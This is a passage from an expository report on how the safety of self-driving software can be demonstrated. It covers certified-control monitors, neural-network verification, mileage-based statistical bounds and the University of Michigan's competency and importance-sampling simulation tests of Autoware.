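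For driving straight ahead, the certificate is a set of lidar points. Each point shows that a laser pulse travelled that far without hitting anything. The main software leaves out the points it classifies as snow. The monitor checks that every remaining point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points reach all the edges of the lane, and that the spaces between them are small. If so, nothing both taller and wider than those spaces can be within the stopping distance. If the software misclassifies a fallen branch as snow, removing its points leaves a hole, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

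The researchers built this on a one-tenth-scale model car. The monitor accepted certificates when confetti simulating snow fell on a clear road, and rejected them when the researchers made the software ignore plastic cables that stood in for branches. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the geometry for up to 100 points.

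This is a real achievement, because the proof holds even if the snow filter makes mistakes or is later changed. It still depends on the sensors, the brakes and the low-level controls. Its coverage is also limited, since a tall, thin pole can fit between the points and the monitor treats a paper bag and a falling rock alike. At the crossing, a pedestrian waiting on the kerb is outside the rectangle that the monitor checks, so the certificate can be valid at the moment she steps off. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules to certificates, which would help with moving traffic but would make the certificates depend on the assumptions behind those rules.

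The monitor's veto can also do harm. If a bug stops the main software from producing a good certificate, the monitor will intervene on a clear road, perhaps with a lorry close behind. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while carrying out a response its designers had intended to be safe.

Certified control fits modular software best, because Jackson and colleagues assume that a logical argument can justify the main controller's design. An end-to-end network turns sensor data into steering commands without producing such an argument. A developer could perhaps add a separate program to select the lidar points, but would then have to make sure it usually found enough points to let the car move.

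### What neural-network verification can prove

Researchers can also try to prove things about the network itself. The leading method, bound propagation, starts from a range of possible inputs and calculates a range that the output cannot leave. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x and y, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates x + y and x − y, and the next adds the results. The output is always 2x, so it lies between −2 and 2. The simplest method calculates that each intermediate value lies between −2 and 2, then adds these ranges without accounting for the shared inputs, which gives an output range of −4 to 4. A better method, CROWN, expresses its bounds in terms of the original inputs and gets the exact range here.

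Both answers are sound, because the calculated range always contains the true output. But if the safe limit is 3, only CROWN can prove that the network stays within it. When the range is too wide to prove whether the network is safe, a verifier can divide the inputs into smaller regions and check each one. This eventually gives a definite answer, but it can take far too long. The problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of neuron, so no known method is fast in every case.

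An annual contest tests what tools for verifying neural networks can prove. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions about a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Image networks were harder. On two with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 129 of 200 questions with a limit of 100 seconds each, proving 100 properties and finding counterexamples to 29. Its developers had set these questions, leaving out any that a basic method could prove. The contest's largest network had 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it concerned changes to a single pixel.

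The main limitation of these tools is how little they prove. A typical result is that a network gives one particular picture, 32 pixels square, the same label after any sufficiently small change to its pixels. The contest's closest task to spotting a pedestrian used a simplified object detector and pictures 52 pixels square. The task was to prove that the detector would still find the same object after small changes. Putting a person in a different coat, or half a metre to the left, changes the pixels too much for such a proof to cover. A proof that covered the crossing would need a mathematical definition of every image that could show a pedestrian there, and that specification is missing.

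Verifiers can also be wrong. Five of the seven tools in the contest gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, even under the looser of the two scoring rules. The organisers also found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the hardware rounded numbers differently. A proof about a car's network should therefore cover the arithmetic of the chip in the car.

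Memory limits the size of network that a verifier can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two processors. One method cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on some wide networks without changing the results. Another halved it, but on a deeper network it loosened the bounds by more than 700, so they were still correct but probably too loose to be useful.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, studied a task closer to driving. They trained four small networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 neurons, to steer a simulated car at 20 mph using one camera. They photographed each point on the route in clear weather and again in fog, at night or in low sun, then blended each pair, pixel by pixel, from 0% to 100% of the bad conditions. Since only the blend varies, the verifier handles one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels, and can check every strength of the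 bad conditions at once.

The researchers based their limit on steering error on how much room the car had in its lane. The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which left 0.668 metres on each side. They calculated how far a constant steering error would carry the car sideways before the error was corrected or the car left the lane, and set the limit at 1.2% of full steering, or about 0.84 degrees. The calculation assumes that such an error lasts roughly 1.85 seconds, a figure the researchers fitted to simulated driving on the highway and reused for the other road. Part of the proof's safety limit therefore comes from an experiment.

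On the second road, one calculation covered 133 camera positions in minutes. Testing every combination of ten strengths at each position would take 10¹³³ runs. The method found conditions in which networks trained only in clear weather failed. Checking only the two ends of the range is not enough, because one network passed at both even though its worst case lay in between.

An equal blend of a foggy picture and a clear one may not look like thin fog. The night pictures show the car's headlights on, so a blend halfway to night shows them half on, which does not happen at dusk. Such differences can matter even when they look small. The researchers abandoned a mathematical model of fog that matched the simulator's images fairly well, because the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulator's fog. They also left out rain, because its random movement did not fit the method,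 and the second road's two junctions. Their result is good evidence that proofs can find steering failures that tests miss, but it does not extend to pedestrians.

### What conditional guarantees are worth

A conditional guarantee replaces uncertainty about the software with uncertainty about the guarantee's assumptions, which helps when the assumptions are easier to test. Nobody can inspect a driving network and determine what it will do at the crossing, but an outsider without access to the code can use a track and a stopwatch to measure whether the car starts braking within half a second and slows at 4 metres per second squared on a wet surface. A city can put a camera at the crossing and count how often people step out less than 30 metres in front of a car. If it records 40 cases in 200,000 crossings, those 40 fall outside the guarantee and are the ones to recreate on the track.

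Some assumptions are much harder to test, such as the assumption that two sensors, each failing once in 100,000 hours, fail independently. Naming them is still useful, because investigators can ask after a crash which assumption failed, and regulators can decide beforehand which ones to accept. The main danger is that people will repeat the conclusion and leave out the conditions. "Provably safe" is a fair description of the following-distance rule, but a passenger who hears it about a whole car will probably think the proof covers much more than it does.

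## How many miles it takes to show safety

The most direct alternative to proving that driving software is safe is to count the harm it causes. An outsider can do this without defining safe driving or seeing the code, using only the number of miles a fleet has driven and the number of harmful events it has caused. But deaths are so rare, even with human drivers, that a fleet has to drive a very large number of miles before its record provides much information about its death rate.

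### The bound for a clean record

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly exp(−rn) when r is small. For example, a fleet that causes one death per 100 million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without one. Over 300 million miles, the chance drops to 5%.

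The probability exp(−rn) falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a tester needs about 3/r miles without a death to say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r. This means that a fleet with a rate of r or more would drive that far without a death at most 5% of the time. The probability that the fleet is safe enough also depends on how likely the tester thought that was beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

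The argument goes back to two papers from 1993 about software in aircraft and other critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing. The observer should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit. How much a tester can show depends on the system,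 the other evidence about it and how much testing the tester can do.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare a car that crashes with a small probability p in each hour of driving with one that never crashes. In a test lasting 1/p hours, the first car has about a 37% chance of not crashing. If it doesn't crash, its record is identical to the second car's, so no analysis of the records can reliably tell the two apart.

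They conclude that validation by mileage is infeasible, but this result alone doesn't show that, since tripling the distance cuts the chance of a misleading record to 5%. The obstacle is the size of 1/p. They want at most one death per billion hours, a thousandth of the rate they estimate for human drivers. That makes 1/p a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph.

### The RAND figures

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the bound to American roads. The national death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the bound came to 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the report, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo's driverless fleet has since driven about 275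 million.

Even a good fleet would often fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, and would pass only 5% of the time. A fleet twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74%. A test that allows one death needs about 435 million miles. The tester has to choose between these tests in advance, because extending the test whenever somebody dies gives a dangerous fleet extra chances to pass.

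Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for injuries and crashes, which are more common, and for more ambitious claims.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate of the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
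| Rate below the human one, if the fleet is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Showing a modest improvement takes so long because the tester has to tell two similar death rates apart. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 43. But luck typically moves a count of 43 by six or seven in either direction, and 95% confidence requires a gap of about 1.6 times that, or 11 deaths. The expected gap at 5 billion miles is only just that large, so a fleet that really was 20% safer would have an even chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance, and a 5% improvement requires 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

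Fleets are much larger now. If Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars drove around the clock at the same speed, they would cover 275 million miles in under four months, but would still need 13 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock asked what test drives could show before the public used the cars. A large commercial fleet can reach 275 million miles, but its passengers and other road users bear the risk in the meantime.

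The human rate is also less certain than these calculations assume. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design, so a fleet that is safer than today's drivers may not be safer than drivers in ten years. The rate also depends on which drivers are chosen. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, used New York's taxis, which had seven crashes involving death or serious injury in about 941 million miles, or one per 134 million. That gives a bound of 401 million miles, almost 50% more than RAND's, but seven crashes are too few to estimate the taxis' own rate precisely.

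### Starting from a prior belief

The tester usually knows something about a car before the test starts, such as simulation results or a proof about one of its safety systems. Bayesian statistics can take this into account by starting with a prior belief, stated as probabilities, and updating it as evidence arrives. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible death rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and the conclusion depends heavily on it when there are few or no deaths.

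Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) proposed a more cautious version, called conservative Bayesian inference, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The assessor states only a limited belief that she can defend. Many full priors are compatible with that belief, and the calculation uses whichever one gives the lowest final confidence.

In the main example, the assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. She does not specify how the remaining 10% of probability is distributed. The least favourable prior assigns it to the car being only just worse than human drivers, because that is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect through road testing.

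Her starting odds are therefore 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car, and she needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. A car 100 times safer than human drivers would drive 69 million miles without a death 99% of the time, and a car at the human level would do so 47% of the time. Driving that far without a death therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.1, from 9 to 19, so the assessor needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

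She had most of her confidence before the driving, which raised it only from 90% to 95%. If she had given the car a 10% chance of being that safe, she would have needed 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a strong prior could come from simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The certified-control monitor is a candidate, though its proof covers only some hazards. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to justify prior beliefs as strong as these claims need. An outsider who cannot inspect the design would have to take the 90% largely on trust.

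A single death eliminates the saving in test miles. A car 100 times safer than human drivers is 100 times less likely to kill someone in any given mile, so one death turns odds of 9 to 1 that the car is this safe into about 11 to 1 against. Reaching 19 to 1 in favour then takes roughly 500 million miles in total, more than the 435 million required by the ordinary test that allows one death.

The conservative calculation is stricter still. It must allow for the possibility that the safe car is almost perfect and causes a death only once in 10¹⁵ miles, through something like a burst tyre. A death is then nearly conclusive evidence that the car being tested is not the safe one, and the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues also consider a fleet with 43 deaths. To claim a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, the assessor would need 79 billion miles, compared with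 6.4 billion if she had started with a neutral prior. In practice, she would have given up her original belief long before the forty-third death.

### Different roads and clustered deaths

These calculations treat all miles as interchangeable, but a car's crash rate depends on where it drives. Suppose a fleet has one serious crash per 200 million miles in ordinary weather and one per 10 million in heavy rain. With the same software, it would have one serious crash per 145 million miles in a city where 2% of its miles are in heavy rain, and one per 42 million in a city where 20% are. A company can also build up a large total on empty roads, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out. An auditor therefore needs to know how the miles divide between types of road, traffic and weather.

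Deaths may also come in clusters, because a faulty update can reach thousands of cars at once and cause several deaths before the company withdraws it. If deaths came five at a time, a fleet with the same death rate would drive five times as far, on average, between fatal events. A record with no deaths would then have to cover about 1.4 billion miles to support the same claim about the death rate.

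*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts that successive miles are independent, her confidence in the car's safety can eventually fall as it drives more miles without failure. This is probably because the car could have a very long clean run either by being very safe or by being mediocre with failures that come in rare bunches. Beyond some point, more clean miles can make the second explanation more likely.

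### Carrying miles over to a new release

Companies also update the software while the miles accumulate, and experts disagree about how much of the old record still counts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strictest view, arguing that changing a single line of the planning software means starting again. Jackson and colleagues agree that a code change invalidates the statistics. Both groups use the point to argue for their own alternatives to mileage. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires the miles to come from the same version. It says a statistical model might allow evidence from one version of ordinary software to count towards another, but that this is probably infeasible for machine learning because nobody can explain the models well enough.

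The strict view has a sound basis because, as Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993, a bad fix can do unlimited harm. But applying it would mean discarding 100 million miles of evidence after a small change to how the car parks, even though most of that evidence would still be relevant.

A much more generous approach is to assume that the software keeps improving and extrapolate the trend. Zhao and colleagues tried this in 2019 with 528 disengagements, in which a safety driver took over from a Waymo test car. They estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. If the latest update made the car much worse, the forecast would not change until the next failure. Disengagements can also become less frequent because safety drivers have come to trust the car and are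 watching it less closely.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) takes a position between these two. It calculates how many miles a new release must drive if the assessor has some confidence that it is no worse than the last one. In its example, the old release has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new release is no worse, it needs no further miles. If she is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if she is 80% confident, about 170 million.

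The last figure is odd, because the old release needed only 69 million miles starting from zero. This is because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old release was 100 times safer than human drivers, while her only starting belief about the new release is 80% confidence that it is no worse than the old one. If that 80% were 99%, the new release would need about 150 million fewer miles. The developer knows what changed, so it is usually best placed to say which confidence level is right.

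The same method applies when a car moves to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends it to a car that stays in one city as the seasons change. The paper finds that existing frameworks for managing change do not specify how much weight to give such prior judgements.

A simpler method is to discount the old miles by a fixed weight. Suppose release A drove 200 million miles and release B has driven 40 million, both without a death. If each of A's miles counts as half a mile, B has 140 million effective miles. Dividing 3 by that distance gives an upper limit of 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate in the RAND study. Other weights give very different results.

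| Weight of A's miles | Effective miles | Upper limit on deaths per 100 million miles | Further clean miles to reach 275 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 240 million | 1.2 | 35 million |
| 50% | 140 million | 2.1 | 135 million |
| 10% | 60 million | 5.0 | 215 million |
| 0% | 40 million | 7.5 | 235 million |

The weight given to A's miles is a judgement, and B's performance may show that it was wrong. If the update introduced a serious fault, A's miles should get no weight, and they cannot reveal the fault. One precaution is to limit how many people a new release can harm while its own record is short. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a staged method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe driving in a limited early deployment gradually supports stronger predictions.

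Frequent updates also limit the total mileage that can count as evidence. Suppose a company issues a new release every 20 million miles, and each update halves the value of all earlier miles. The effective total is then 20 + 10 + 5 million and so on, which never exceeds 40 million however long the fleet drives. If each update preserves 90% of the value, the limit is 200 million. Reaching 275 million at that pace would require each update to preserve about 93%.

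## How an outside test works

New drivers get a licence by passing a short test in chosen situations, without first having to drive hundreds of millions of clean miles. In October 2024 Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, called on the US government to create a similar national test for driving software. Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver’s test like humans*, reports that Liu wanted it to check whether a car can turn left without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign, and yield to a small pedestrian. Liu argued that the test would keep poorly performing cars off the road, but acknowledged no test could prevent all crashes.

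Colford made a similar proposal in *Independent validation will help AVs meet higher safety standards*, suggesting that regulators start with the 100 most common situations, such as merging into freeway traffic. His employer, which made simulation software for automated vehicles, stood to gain from the idea.

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a detailed method and its results in two papers. The Behavioral Competency Test, called the Driver Licensing Test in a May 2025 version, puts the car in set situations and checks whether it crashes. The Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. The researchers tried these black-box tests mainly on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system.

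### Building the competency test

The testers start with a library of driving skills and keep those the car will need in its operational design domain. For Autoware, the domain was city streets with a 30 mph limit, by day, in sunny or cloudy weather. The researchers chose 14 skills, which they call behavioral competencies, including following another car, turning left across traffic, responding to a pedestrian and stopping at a traffic light.

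Liu and colleagues report that the crash types related to these skills made up 63.3% of all reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. A car with all 14 skills would not necessarily avoid that share of crashes, because the figure includes, for instance, every rear-end crash, even those that began in a way no test case covers.

The testers turn each skill into a scenario with a few adjustable numbers. In the cut-in scenario, the tested car drives straight ahead and a vehicle in the next lane moves in front of it. The testers cannot set the tested car's speed, so they first measure how fast it drives on an empty road. Autoware drove at 8.3 metres per second (19 mph). They then define each cut-in by the gap between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds when the other vehicle starts to move sideways. From that moment, the other vehicle follows a fixed path at constant speed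 and does not react to the tested car.

To find out which combinations occur on real roads, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a dataset of recorded traffic. They graded each combination by how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision. In the simplest version of this calculation, a car that brakes at once when closing at v metres per second with a gap of d metres needs a deceleration of at least v²/(2d). The table applies this formula to a closing speed of 3 metres per second and uses the researchers' limits for each level.

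| Gap | Braking needed | Risk level | Limits of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.2 m/s² | Trivial | Up to 0.27 m/s² |
| 5 m | 0.9 m/s² | Low | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² |
| 2 m | 2.3 m/s² | Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² |
| 1 m | 4.5 m/s² | High | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 9.0 m/s² | Infeasible | Above 7.06 m/s² |

Most of these limits come from human driving. Drivers braked at less than 1.96 metres per second squared in 90% of the recorded cut-ins, and at less than 4.41 in 99%. The highest limit, 7.06, is about the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road. The testers left out trivial cases, which would show little, and infeasible ones, which no car could pass. They drew 36 cut-ins from the three remaining levels, sampling more densely where the risk was higher. The 14 scenarios had 783 cases in total.

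The test should be equally hard for every company that takes it. Mcity (2020), the Michigan test centre, proposed in an earlier version that every manufacturer should get the same number of cases at each difficulty level, though the cases could differ. Varying the cases would also make it harder for a company to tune its software to the test.

The testers run each case three times to allow for variation in the car's behaviour. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails the whole competency. A car must have all 14 competencies to pass. The rule is strict, but three runs can miss occasional crashes. A car that crashes one time in ten in a particular case has only a 27% chance of crashing at least once in three runs.

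### How much a pass proves

The researchers attach a confidence level of 95% to their sampling of cases. They assume that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones, and that this range of similar cases is smaller for harder cases. When the ranges around the passed cases cover enough of the possible cut-ins, they certify that the car has the skill. In their cut-in example, they assume zero chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case. The 95% therefore depends on an assumption about how smoothly the software's behaviour varies, which outsiders cannot check from the passes alone.

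Autoware had no collisions in its 108 cut-in runs (36 cases, three times each). If the runs were independent, the bound from a clean record, which uses only these counts, would put its collision rate in similar cut-ins below about 3/108, or 2.8%, with 95% confidence. But repeats of the same case may not add much information. When another vehicle turned left across the car's path, the three runs agreed in all 99 cases. If the same were true of cut-ins, the bound would be closer to 3/36, or 8%. The tested cut-ins were deliberately difficult, so a car with an 8% collision rate in them would crash far less often in everyday ones.

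### Autoware's competency results

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competencies, so it failed the test overall. It had no collisions when another vehicle cut in, when it followed a vehicle, when a vehicle alongside strayed into its lane, when a pedestrian used a crosswalk, when a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, or at traffic lights.

| Situation | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
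| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the car's lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Another vehicle turns left across the car's path | 99 | 55.6% |
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| The car turns right | 37 | 32.4% |
| The car merges into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Another vehicle turns right in front of the car | 72 | 2.8% |
| The car turns left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% |

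The pedestrian results are the most informative. The car approached at 5 metres per second (11 mph) whether or not there was a crosswalk. At a crosswalk, it started to brake within 0.6 to 1.5 seconds of the pedestrian stepping out and never hit her in 150 runs. Away from a crosswalk, when it braked at all, it started after 1.0 to 3.1 seconds and usually braked too gently. Perception errors cannot explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and supplied the exact position of every road user. The fault must be in how Autoware predicts what people will do or plans its response.

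When an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane, Autoware never steered out of the way. It moved sideways by at most 3.4 centimetres in 153 runs. The developers can act on this finding, and the testers needed only the car's position to make it.

Some failures appeared in only one of the three runs. In one case, a vehicle turned right in front of the car about 1.25 seconds before a collision would have occurred. Autoware crashed without braking in one run. In the other two, it had up to 0.03 seconds longer, and it braked and avoided the collision. A tester who ran this case only once would have had a good chance of missing the problem.

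The results also cast doubt on the risk levels. Away from a crosswalk, the car hit the pedestrian in 78% of low-risk runs and 73% of high-risk ones. In some high-risk cases, the car got past before she reached its path, while in many low-risk cases it had plenty of time to stop but failed to. The levels measure how hard a car would have to brake, and this software failed for other reasons. Sampling low-risk cases more sparsely is reasonable if the software handles them reliably, which Autoware did not do.

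The other vehicles follow a script, so some collisions count less against Autoware than others. In six roundabout runs, Autoware took priority over a merging vehicle and then braked almost to a halt, and the other vehicle hit it from behind. A human driving the other vehicle might have stopped in time. Autoware's braking was still poor, but the collision rates in the table are not estimates of what would happen among drivers who react.

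Software can also pass while driving poorly, since only a collision counts as a failure. When a vehicle alongside strayed into its lane, Autoware avoided contact in all 108 runs, but in 31 of them its car's front reached or passed the other vehicle's rear. In the cut-in runs, it braked at about 2 metres per second squared whether it needed 0.1 or almost 5. Braking much harder than necessary could cause a vehicle behind to run into the car, but the cut-in scenario doesn't include one.

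The researchers therefore also grade the runs without a collision on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. They use measures such as the smallest gap and the time between one road user leaving a shared space and the other entering it. They took some of the limits between grades from standards and studies of human driving, and chose the rest themselves. The grades do not affect whether a car passes the test.

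### Simulating ordinary traffic

A car could handle all 14 situations well and still crash often because it keeps getting into them, for instance by staying in other drivers' blind spots. The Driving Intelligence Test is meant to measure both how often the software gets into such situations and how well it handles them. It puts the software in a simulated copy of the Michigan test site, which has a 1,000-foot main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The software drives laps among simulated vehicles whose starting positions and behaviour change each time, which makes it hard to train a car for the test.

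The simulated drivers have to make mistakes as often as real ones. Liu and colleagues gave each of them a small chance of briefly failing to notice one of its six nearest neighbours. These lapses led to red-light violations, dangerous cut-ins and conflicts at roundabouts. The researchers then adjusted the chances of different errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembled the real one. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for drivers in Michigan.

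That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers tuned the simulator to match real crash statistics. A simulator can produce the right number of crashes even if its drivers behave unrealistically in the seconds before them. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, adds that people may drive differently around an automated car.

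A car as safe as these simulated drivers would cover about 330,000 miles between crashes, so most of the simulation would be uneventful. The researchers speed it up with a method from *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021). At each moment, for every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make next, a program multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that it would lead to a crash. The program adds up the results for each vehicle and makes dangerous manoeuvres much more likely for the vehicle with the highest total. The other vehicles keep driving naturally.

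Suppose a van beside the car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in during the next second. The program might raise that to 1 in 2. If the van cuts in and the car hits it, the crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash, because the program made the manoeuvre 5,000 times as likely as on a real road.

### Weighting the crashes

This technique is importance sampling. If the testers run n simulations, the estimated probability of a crash per run is

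P ≈ (1/n) × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)

Here c is 1 if a run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight w is the run's probability in natural traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. If the program interferes several times in a run, w is the product of the ratios for each interference.

The weights make the estimate correct on average. Suppose a certain crash has probability p in natural traffic and q in the altered traffic. It appears in a share q of the runs and counts as p/q each time, so it contributes q × p/q = p. This works for every kind of crash that can still happen in the altered traffic.

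Replacing plain simulation with a more efficient method can greatly reduce the number of runs a test needs. The lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) show that plain simulation needs about 100/p runs to estimate a small probability p with a relative error of 10%. The number of crashes varies by roughly its square root, so testers need about 100 crashes to keep the variation to about 10, or 10%. If the probability of a crash is one in a million per run, that takes about 100 million runs.

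Suppose the altered traffic produces a crash once in 100 runs, and every crash has the same weight. The weight is 0.000001/0.01, or 0.0001. In 10,000 runs the testers should see about 100 crashes, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0001/10,000, or one in a million. The relative error is still about 10%, but the test takes a ten-thousandth as many runs.

In practice the weights differ, and a few large ones can dominate the result. If 99 crashes each have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, that single crash supplies half of the estimate. The 100 crashes are then only as informative as about four with equal weights, and the relative error rises from 10% to about 50%. In Owen's example, which estimates the time needed to finish a software project, the first attempt at importance sampling made 10,000 runs only as informative as about five. Changing which outcomes the sampling made more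 likely fixed the problem.

### Failures that the program does not look for

The problem is more serious when the testers make the wrong events more likely. Suppose a car crashes in one run per million because of cut-ins and in three per million because it drives into stopped lorries, for a true total of four per million. If the program makes only cut-ins more common, 10,000 runs have a 97% chance of including no crash with a lorry. The testers will then report about one crash per million, with an apparent error of 10%. In the other 3% of tests, a lorry crash occurs and counts at almost full weight, which raises the estimate to about 100 per million.

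The average over many such tests is still four per million, so the method is statistically unbiased. But almost every individual test gives a quarter of the true rate. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this can happen when the sampling misses one of the ways to fail, and that the usual check on the size of the error may not detect it.

The Michigan method runs this risk because the testers do not know how the car will respond to each manoeuvre, so the program estimates the danger from a model of human driving. Human drivers rarely run into a stationary vehicle in plain view, so the program may rarely arrange that situation. Yet Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 often failed to brake for such an obstacle. The model becomes less useful for finding a car's weaknesses as they diverge from a human driver's.

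Feng and colleagues limit the problem by letting the chosen vehicle behave naturally in 10% to 50% of its decisions. Liu and colleagues say they use the same setting but give its value as 3,000, which is not a possible share of decisions, so another laboratory would have to ask them what they did. Arief and colleagues suggest calculating an upper limit on the crash probability instead of a single estimate. Their method learns which situations lead to a crash and errs only by including too many. It assumes that making a situation worse never turns a crash into a safe outcome. In pedestrian tests, Autoware avoided a crash in some harder cases but crashed in easier ones, which suggests that this assumption may not hold for real driving software.

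There is good evidence that the Michigan method can work. Feng and colleagues tested two simple driving programs on a simulated highway with the altered traffic, and ran enough plain simulations to check the results. With the altered traffic, the first program needed 87,400 runs instead of 43.9 million, about 500 times fewer. The second needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. For the second program, the two approaches also agreed on how often each type of crash occurred, within the precision of the test. The method had to alter fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the car.

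The first driving program used the same models of human driving that the testers used to predict its behaviour, so it was easy to test. The second had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, which makes the test result more convincing. Both programs were much simpler than a robotaxi's software, and they were tested on highways, which have no pedestrians or junctions. Nobody can make the same check on a very safe car in a complicated city, because the plain simulation would take too long.

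### Autoware's crash rate

Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps in around 936 hours of computing. Liu and colleagues estimated its crash rate at 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles. The simulated rate includes every contact, even those below 5 mph, while the human rate comes from crash records that probably leave out many minor bumps. Correcting for this would reduce the ratio, but Autoware would still crash far more often than a human driver.

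This result is a weak test of importance sampling, because Autoware crashes often enough that plain simulation would be manageable. Testers would see 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. With a car as safe as a human driver, they would need 33 million miles to see that many. The method is most valuable for cars that rarely crash, but the Michigan researchers have not yet published a result for a full driving system of that kind.

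The laps also exposed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. In a small roundabout, a vehicle sometimes edged towards Autoware as it entered. Autoware planned a new path to keep its distance and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a scenario written in advance could easily have missed it. The researchers reported the fault to the developers, who fixed it.

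Autoware also crashed several times in roundabouts because it took its right of way when another driver was clearly not going to stop. At a junction, it stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light and blocked traffic because it predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would drive straight through. The researchers traced this to prediction software that ignores traffic lights, a limitation already noted in Autoware's public manual. With a closed system, they could have reported that the car stopped, but they would have needed the company to tell them why.

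### On the test track

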